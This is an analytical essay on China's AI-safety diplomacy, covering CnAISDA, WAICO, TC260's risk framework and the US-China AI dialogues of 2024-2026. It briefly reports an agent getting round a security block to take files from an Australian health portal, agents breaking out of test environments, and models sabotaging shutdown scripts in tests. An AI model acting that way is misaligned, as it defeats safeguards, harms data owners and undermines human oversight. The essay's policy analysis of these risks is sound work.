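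The experts seem more worried about frontier risk than the government that backs them. Singer and colleagues describe several as genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Singer and colleagues expected WAIC in July 2025 to be an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, judged by whether top leaders took frontier safety seriously and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was mixed. CnAISDA reissued the companies' safety commitments there, but Premier Li Qiang's published remarks on human control were general, and the main announcement was WAICO.

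Geopolitechs expected WAICO to displace CnAISDA. WAICO has probably displaced it as China's most visible international AI body, since diplomats now promote WAICO constantly. But WAICO's members are governments, and none of its published functions makes it a counterpart to foreign testing institutes.

CnAISDA's experts have also continued to speak at conferences. In February 2026, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. That July, Xue spoke at a safety forum that Concordia AI held during WAIC. AI Safety in China lists recursive self-improvement among the forum's topics, but the official proposals China released at WAIC don't mention it.

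### An expert report that cites the framework

The World Internet Conference began in 2014 as an annual event that the CAC helped organize and became an international organization in 2022. In December 2025, its AI committee published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. Contributors came from Chinese state bodies, foreign institutions, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax.

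The experts list versions 1.0 and 2.0 of TC260's framework among China's contributions, next to the Global AI Governance Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan. They also mention NIST's risk framework from the United States and guidance from Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Six months later, China's own white paper on global governance left TC260's framework out of a similar list. So a foreign reader could learn of the framework more easily from the experts' international report than from the white paper.

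Zeng's team also describes the risks in the same order as TC260's three classes. The team may have taken this order from the framework, though many writers would naturally choose it.

Catastrophic risk has its own section, on anticipating and preventing "major global risks". The opening chapter covers more familiar problems, with figures for cyberattacks and deepfakes. It also reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. That count comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the increase probably reflects journalists' growing interest in AI. Most of the incidents involve issues such as digital security, privacy and transparency, so a sharp rise in them is little evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

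As a remedy, the experts want a global system of AI safety and governance centered on the UN, and they look to other fields of international cooperation for lessons. They also complain about export controls and "technological blockades", so one of Beijing's standard grievances appears even in this expert channel. A UN system would include countries that only use AI, which is an advantage in handling risks that cross borders. But it would need agreement from governments with very different ideas about what AI safety means, and China and the United States had trouble with that even in bilateral talks.

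### Geneva, May 2024

China was slow to agree to AI talks with the United States. A former Biden administration official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China's first response was "essentially a cold shoulder", because it resented American export controls. It changed its mind after realizing that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and that it had little to lose by talking. The two presidents met in San Francisco in 2023 and agreed to a dialogue.

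The only round of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A Chinese state television program, republished by 水母网 as *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), lists the topics as the risks of AI technology and global governance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls.

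Carnegie concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations. The choice of delegates mattered because a diplomat can repeat that AI must be controllable, but probably can't explain how Chinese laboratories test whether their models help with biological weapons. TC260 hadn't published its framework yet, so the Chinese delegation couldn't have presented it.

That November, at a summit in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with helping to produce this agreement. The agreement is valuable, but it concerns what armed forces let AI decide, and neither government would be breaking it if a company lost control of a model.

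### Reopening the talks in 2026

The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risk for two years. Xi did tell Trump at the 2025 APEC summit that they had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, according to AI Safety in China. Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026, and on 19 May the Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, as reported in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

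The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors". This aim is close to TC260's worry about terrorists and extremists. It also concerns open weights, because a non-state actor can download a Chinese open-weight model as easily as a university can. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had been less specific before the summit. He wanted a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check the brakes before setting off, much as Ding Xuexiang had said at Davos.

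Chinese experts filled in some of what the officials left out. AI Safety in China collected their proposals from the days around Trump's visit:

- **Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University:** technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, talks about terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. She was particularly worried about non-state actors' cyber and biological capabilities.
- **Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua University:** more detailed rules for AI in nuclear command, and joint work on loss of control over agents and misuse by terrorists.
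- **Cai Cuihong, Fudan University:** exchanges on testing methods and incident reports, limited to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks and autonomous systems that slip out of control.

The think tank CICIR, which has ties to China's Ministry of State Security, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and other security problems. It also argued that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead the world toward effective governance. This fits poorly with China's usual insistence that AI governance belongs under the UN and that every country deserves an equal say.

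These experts' agendas are far closer to the framework than Xie's remarks are, and a foreign negotiator could have based a meeting on any of them, although none of the experts was setting government policy.

### What were the conditions?

Just before Trump arrived, People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, described AI safety risks as a challenge shared with the United States. On 1 June it published a commentary on cooperation between the two countries that began positively but attached conditions to its support for talks, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026).

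Cai's May article gives a fuller idea of the terms Chinese experts had in mind. She wanted information to flow both ways, and said China wouldn't accept being "folded passively" into review systems that the United States had designed alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, and wanted developing countries included.

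Some of these terms would improve the talks. China has little reason to report its own accidents if the United States won't report any. The condition about open-source models is harder to reconcile with the subject of the talks. If the two sides want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, they will have to discuss whether a company may publish the weights of a model with those capabilities, whatever they call such a restriction.

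Export controls remain the larger obstacle. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes. He also cites a state-media opinion piece accusing the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Carnegie discusses a possible "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The exchange would favor China unless Washington could verify those commitments, because it can't easily take back chips after they are sold.

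### The Washington summit

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the May summit. The first reported exchange came about four months after the summit, during trade consultations on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the discussions candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. Bessent gave more detail. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the two sides wanted a hotline and aimed to agree on the main AI risks, such as runaway agents.

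By September, the American side had publicly put both loss of control and access by non-state actors on the agenda. Less than a week before these talks, TC260 had published version 3.0 of the framework, which included reports of agents breaking out of test environments. Chinese negotiators could have pointed to their own regulator's document and said that they were also worried about loss of control.

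Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, he said the two countries should each play to their strengths rather than guard against each other. He proposed continuing the AI dialogue, exchanging views on risks and benefits, and jointly preventing misuse. He also said humans must keep control of the technology. He didn't say who might misuse AI or for what, and the readout doesn't mention the framework.

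The governments then announced the outcome separately. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. China's text uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House's uses "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. The American name therefore doesn't mean that the forum is about the most extreme risks, though it can sound that way because researchers use "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text kept "AI".

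The more important result was an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xiao and Cai had both suggested a similar channel in May. The idea also had American supporters, including OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

An incident in Australia shows how a channel could help. Chinese state television reported that in June an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data hit a security block, found another way into a government health data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might well have suspected an American attack. A quick explanation from the US government could have calmed them, provided they believed it and OpenAI had told the US government in time. Xiao had warned in May that one country could mistake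 a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. TC260's five risk levels and its guide to grading incidents could help settle which incidents qualify. The American side might reject both, but starting from a draft would be easier than starting with nothing.

### Was China changing its approach?

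On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China was adjusting its position, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The reporter said that China favored a broad, multilateral approach while the United States preferred a narrower one centered on safety and warnings between particular countries, and that the new channel seemed to follow the American idea.

Spokesperson Guo Jiakun didn't answer directly. According to Xinhua, he said that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and kept contributing "Chinese solutions", but was also willing to keep talking to the United States. These positions are compatible, because only a few countries have companies that could cause a frontier AI incident, and a hotline among 190 governments would be hard to run. But Guo missed an opportunity to say what the Chinese solutions were, since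 TC260 had published the latest version of one two weeks earlier.

### Shenzhen, and an unclear November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", in remarks quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. This was the most concrete public agenda so far, and it suited China, since TC260 has written about testing and human decisions since 2024.

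Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for better communication and coordination to guard against AI's "security risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He used the second phrase in his July speech in Shanghai too. He again names no specific hazard, and the phrase "loss of control" doesn't appear.

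BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a stronger result, but Xinhua's account includes no such agreement. Trump also told the APEC leaders that day that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could oppose global rules and still accept a few bilateral ones. But without a text, the content of the guardrails is unknown, so it is safer not to count them yet.

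It is also uncertain whether the dialogue met again in November, as the September announcement had promised, because no public readout is known to show that a separate round took place. The status of the incident channel is unclear too. By early October, Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society had told Chinese state television that he understood it was already running. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Both could be true if the governments had exchanged contact details but settled little else.

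More meetings are likely. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. She also describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, the issue that had divided the delegations in Geneva.

### Does the partner matter, or the format?

China clearly discusses frontier risk with other countries, and it does so more with the United States than with most. The two countries have a dedicated AI dialogue and, at least on paper, a channel for reporting incidents. But Xi's published remarks to Trump were about as general as his remarks to the delegates in Shanghai. The public references to non-state actors, runaway agents and testing before release came from Bessent. No Chinese official appears to have cited the framework in the published accounts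 of the 2026 talks.

How specifically Chinese speakers describe AI risks seems to depend more on whether they are experts or officials than on whether they are addressing Americans. Chinese experts writing or speaking under their own names discuss biological threats, AI self-improvement and loss of control, and their audience isn't limited to Americans. Contributors to the World Internet Conference report included people from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, a Brazilian university and an Arab technology organization. Officials speaking for the state mostly limit themselves to "misuse" and "human control", even in talks with the United States, the country best placed to discuss the hazards in detail.

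The main reason for doubt is that the public sees only summaries of the official talks. Xinhua could have trimmed Xi's remarks to Trump, as it did his January speech to the Politburo. Chinese officials may also have discussed the framework in working meetings, where technical documents are more useful than at a summit. The agenda Bessent described in November would have been hard to cover without such technical detail. Even if the framework never came up, American negotiators could read it in English.

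Governments outside these talks can also read the experts' work. But they have no known equivalent of the incident channel, even though many of them are more likely than the United States to be customers for Chinese models.

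## Why might the proposals say less than the framework?

Chinese regulators have published descriptions of AI's worst dangers every year since 2024, in both Chinese and English. The proposals China writes for other governments mostly leave those dangers out. At least six explanations are plausible, and several could be true together. Each has consequences that an outsider can check.

### What developing countries want

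China's proposals mainly address developing countries, whose governments want computing power, models and training. The drafters may leave out the safety detail because these governments have more urgent problems than an AI that escapes human control. Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's collection that the NDRC's plan refers to contributing scientific public goods to the Global South.

If this were the main reason, China should be more specific with countries that build frontier models. In public it isn't. Xi's remarks to Trump were about as general as his speech in Shanghai. Developing countries are also willing to hear about hazards. Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of WAICO, signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentions several hazards. Scholars at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argue that cooperation with the Global South has to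 go beyond equipment and short courses and should build, among other things, tools for safety evaluation.

A sentence on biological weapons would also take little room. The audience explains why most of an action plan is about data and infrastructure, but not why its paragraph on safety is so general.

### Who writes the proposals

Perhaps the people who know about the hazards don't write the diplomatic texts. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes such a division of labor between the CAC's regulators and the Foreign Ministry's diplomats. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership quietly asked the NDRC, until then mainly an economic planner, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Sheehan also notes that the officials with real power are often not the ones with experience or skill in dealing with foreigners.

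If a proposal's content depends on who wrote it, proposals from economic planners should be vague and those from the regulator specific. The NDRC's plan is vague, as expected, but the CAC's initiative on AI agents contains almost nothing on frontier hazards, even though the CAC guides the framework. A separate international office of the CAC may have drafted the initiative, but that office could have consulted its colleagues.

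The other agencies have more contact with the subject than the explanation assumes. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department coordinates the ministry's work on AI, and arms control specialists would understand the danger of pathogens without TC260's guidance. The CAC sent officials to the Geneva talks in 2024. Sheehan was told that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's founding document from February 2025 calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Seventeen months later, the NDRC published a cooperation plan that doesn't mention such risks.

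Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation, but incentives may be a better one. Planners get credit for projects and diplomats get credit for signed agreements, and neither group gains much from listing ways AI could kill people.

### Are international declarations always vague?

Governments that disagree tend to settle on wording that nobody objects to. If that alone explains why China's proposals say less than its framework, declarations from other countries should be just as general. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain organized, is a reasonable comparison because it is short, non-binding and from the same autumn as Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

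The declaration's 28 signatory countries and the European Union single out the most capable general-purpose models. They warn that deliberate misuse or unintended problems in controlling such models could cause catastrophic harm, and they are particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. By the standard used earlier for China's proposals, the declaration names loss of control and probably AI-enabled cyberattack, and its mention of biotechnology at least strongly hints at biological weapons. It doesn't mention self-improving AI or open weights, but it still names more hazards than the four Chinese texts, which together name one.

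The comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because Britain called the summit specifically to discuss frontier safety and invited a small group, while China's proposals cover all of AI policy and address everyone. The statement from the 2026 APEC forum, which includes the United States, contains even less on frontier risk than China's own texts, so the subject of a meeting evidently has a large effect on what its statement covers.

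But the need for compromise can't explain much of the gap, because China didn't have to negotiate most of these texts. The 2023 initiative, the NDRC's plan and the CAC's initiative are Chinese documents, so no foreign delegation could have removed a line about pathogens. China had also just shown that it would sign a more specific text written by others.

### A leadership that hasn't decided

Sheehan offers a different account in the ChinaTalk interview from May 2026. He says AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, but that the government hadn't made up its mind about it. He bases this partly on conversations in September 2025, when he asked people involved in version 2.0 of the framework what its passages on misuse and loss of control meant for policy. They told him the issue was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought.

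A standards committee can publish a list of dangers without committing anyone to act. A diplomat who raises one of those dangers with other governments will be asked what China intends to do about it, and may have no approved answer. If this is the reason, experts would be specific and officials vague at home as well as abroad, and that is roughly the pattern. The expert report for the World Internet Conference in late 2025 discusses AI misuse in the chemical, biological and nuclear fields, and emergency plans for suspending risky experiments. But AI Safety in China found that the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and don't discuss its safety.

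The best documentary evidence for indecision comes from CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry. On 24 November 2025 it published a 58-page report that ranks AI risks by how severe they are, how likely they are and how mature the technology behind them is. AI Safety in China summarizes the result:

- **High priority:** severe, likely risks that current systems already show. CAICT gives no examples.
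- **Medium:** data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are likely but less severe.
- **Medium-low:** self-aware AI and loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence. CAICT considers these very severe but unlikely in the near term.
- **Low:** for example, risks from applications that are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But an official who followed this ranking would deal first with chatbots that leak data, and would see little reason to include loss of control in a diplomatic proposal. Waiting for a risk to mature makes sense when people can repair the damage afterwards, but the method's weakness is that counting technological maturity lowers the rank of any danger that hasn't happened yet, however bad it would be.

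The report doesn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, which is odd because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly warned about it four months earlier. A second CAICT report, from January 2026, says the probability of someone using AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. It also describes models that sabotaged their shutdown scripts in tests, but places self-aware AI in the distant future.

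A think tank's ranking isn't the leadership's, though Yu briefed the Politburo two months after the first report came out. At that session, Xi listed technology slipping out of control among the new risks, so either Yu told the Politburo something more worrying than his institute had published or Xi had other sources. Sheehan's account also covers the period before April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because of its cybersecurity risks. Some of his contacts said officials in Beijing were treating Mythos as one more cyber problem, while others said officials seemed shaken.

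On weapons, Sheehan suggests more tentatively that American officials think of terrorists as foreigners who might attack at any time, while Chinese officials think of them mainly as a domestic problem, and so worry less about strangers using a chatbot and a laboratory to make weapons. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official who was in the same conversation, disagreed. He described the Party as obsessed with worst cases, and thought its relative calm came from assumptions about what AI can do, which may be changing. Neither view explains why the proposals also omit loss of control.

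### What naming a hazard could cost

If China asks other countries to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons, it can expect questions about its own models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Kimi is open-weight, so foreign officials might then demand inspections or limits on releases. This would give China's competitors an argument against one of its most successful exports.

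Chinese testers have been discreet about such results. In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated two of them high-risk. In one set of tests, non-experts got working attack code in about a third of attempts. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most published results are anonymous, which makes them much less useful to a foreign hospital choosing a model.

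Beijing also suspects that foreign safety warnings serve foreign interests. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier development worldwide, with China's cooperation. The Foreign Ministry called the idea "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that the American companies wanted to protect their market dominance. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't slow down on American terms. An article in China-US Focus describes a broader belief that the United States talks about security in order to contain China's development. Officials who believe this may avoid vocabulary that sounds American, even when their own experts use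 it.

These reactions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a government can reject a slowdown and still warn about biological weapons. TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework two days after Amodei's essay. If Beijing were determined to hide the risks of open weights, it would be unlikely to let a committee guided by the CAC describe them in English, and DeepSeek wouldn't have paid outsiders to test its model. Concern about cost is a more convincing explanation if it depends on the type of document, because a diplomatic proposal invites other countries to ask for remedies, while a technical catalog leaves China free to choose its own.

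Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press that Beijing hasn't yet settled how to balance open models against control. He reads Xi's Shanghai speech as supporting both, in line with Xi's old formula that development is the foundation of security and security the precondition of development. If the leadership is undecided, it would have a reason to keep open weights out of international proposals, because a promise made abroad could rule out one of its options at home.

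### Safety language as a way to gain standing

Some critics think China talks about AI safety mainly to gain influence. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports their view that Beijing uses talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls, and concedes that they may be right. If so, safety language would appear on prestigious occasions and require little of China.

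The origin of CnAISDA partly supports the critics. Sheehan writes that China didn't want to miss out on the international network of AI safety institutes that the Biden administration was assembling in 2024. Foreign contacts told it that it would need its own institute to be considered. But some of the Chinese experts who pushed for one were also concerned about the risks of AI.

The arms control white paper of November 2025 is a small example of the same thing. It links AI to chemical weapons but not to biological or nuclear ones. AI Safety in China suggests that the government may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop it had co-hosted on AI and chemical weapons. If so, the white paper mentioned this risk because China had an achievement to report alongside it.

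China's desire for international standing explains why the proposals mention safety, but it doesn't explain nearly as well why they leave out the hazards. A government that wanted to be praised as responsible would probably present its most detailed warnings. The ChinaFile contributor also sees China paying more attention to AI risks as the technology advances, which it wouldn't need to do if its concern were only for show.

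### Why did Xi mention loss of control in July 2026?

Xi's first known public mention of losing control of AI came as Chinese models approached the frontier. Moonshot announced its powerful Kimi K3 during the conference where he spoke. Developing countries wanted much the same things as a year earlier, the ministries had much the same jobs, and diplomatic language was no less cautious. These factors may explain a lasting gap between the framework and the proposals, but they don't explain why Xi's remarks changed.

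The timing fits the idea, suggested by Xiaomeng Lu's comments in DigiChina's collection, that China wants standing, because a country with weak models gains little by promising to control them. It also fits the idea that China's leaders are gradually making up their minds. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles with the country's view of its own technology and economy. Alarm over ChatGPT pushed leaders toward development, and by the same logic growing confidence should leave more room for control.

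Self-interest may help explain which dangers China raises abroad, even though stronger Chinese models give Beijing more to lose from talk of danger. Xi warned about agents getting out of control. The best-known recent cases involve American companies, and closed models can escape as well as open ones. He left out misuse for weapons, which would point more directly at models that anyone can download, and he encouraged open source in the same speech. Similarly, the conference's Chair's Statement contains a warning about critical infrastructure, which Chinese officials fear for at home, but only a general phrase about terrorists. These few cases suggest that China more readily raises dangers to which it feels exposed than dangers that its own exports might increase.

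The date alone can't establish why the proposals include less than the framework, because too much happened in those months. Xi warned the Politburo in January, and Mythos alarmed governments in April.

The CAC's initiative on agents, released on the same day as Xi's speech, fits indecision or self-interest better than a division of labor. The regulator knew about the hazards and wrote the text alone, yet still kept it general. That could be partly because its audience mainly wants agents to work across borders. Overall, the most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders haven't decided which international limits they would accept, and that their interest in open models makes them cautious about inviting any. The needs of developing countries then determine what the proposals cover instead.

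### Does it matter?

Defenders of the proposals could fairly answer that nothing important is missing. Chinese governance normally starts with general wording. Xi's 2023 initiative gave risk levels and testing one line each, and TC260 began to fill in the details within a year. The Fudan center thinks global governance is now making a similar move, from statements of principle to institutions and projects. A phrase like "misuse by terrorists" already covers biological weapons, and countries that would be reluctant to sign a detailed text can sign a general one now and add an annex later.

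The defenders could also draw on Sheehan (2026), *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, though he doesn't make their argument. He expects each country to make the most important decisions domestically, out of national self-interest, and thinks binding agreements are unlikely for now. He cares far more that both countries build AI more safely than that they agree on the same measures. If he is right, leaving a sentence out of an action plan does little harm as long as TC260 and the companies do their work.

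This is a good argument about China and the United States, which can both test their own models. It is less reassuring for a country that only downloads models, because that country has no say in how developers train them and depends on others to tell it what to check before a ministry installs one. Sheehan's article also contains an answer to the defenders. He warns that leaders who have no information about the other side's tests and safeguards will assume the worst, and he wants the two countries to share methods of testing for dangerous abilities. To do that, officials would have to mention the dangers they are testing for.

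China's international proposals have not become more detailed as its domestic framework has. Their clause about terrorists has barely changed since 2023, although TC260 has since described the danger behind it in much more detail. At home, the CAC could tell a committee to turn principles into guidance. WAICO has no published safety function to do this internationally, so the proposals' general wording could go without detailed guidance for years.

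### What would separate the explanations?

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Audience | China names hazards in texts for countries with frontier developers, but not in texts for developing countries |
| Division of labor | Proposals become specific once TC260's experts help to draft them |
| Genre | Early Chinese drafts name hazards, and foreign negotiators remove them |
| Undecided leadership | Proposals become specific soon after Beijing sets binding limits at home |
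| Interest | China names runaway agents and cyberattacks abroad, but still avoids weapons misuse and open weights after setting limits at home |
| Standing | Safety language grows at major events, while China avoids any commitment that others could check |

Drafts and minutes would be the most direct evidence, but Chinese ministries rarely publish them. The draft export controls may provide an earlier test. If the ministries begin to refuse licenses because a model could help with biological weapons, Beijing will have taken a position on that risk at home, and its next proposal to other governments should show whether indecision was why earlier ones said less. WAICO's first text on safety would also help, particularly if Brazil or Indonesia asks for the kind of language that both countries accepted at Bletchley and China has to accept or reject it.
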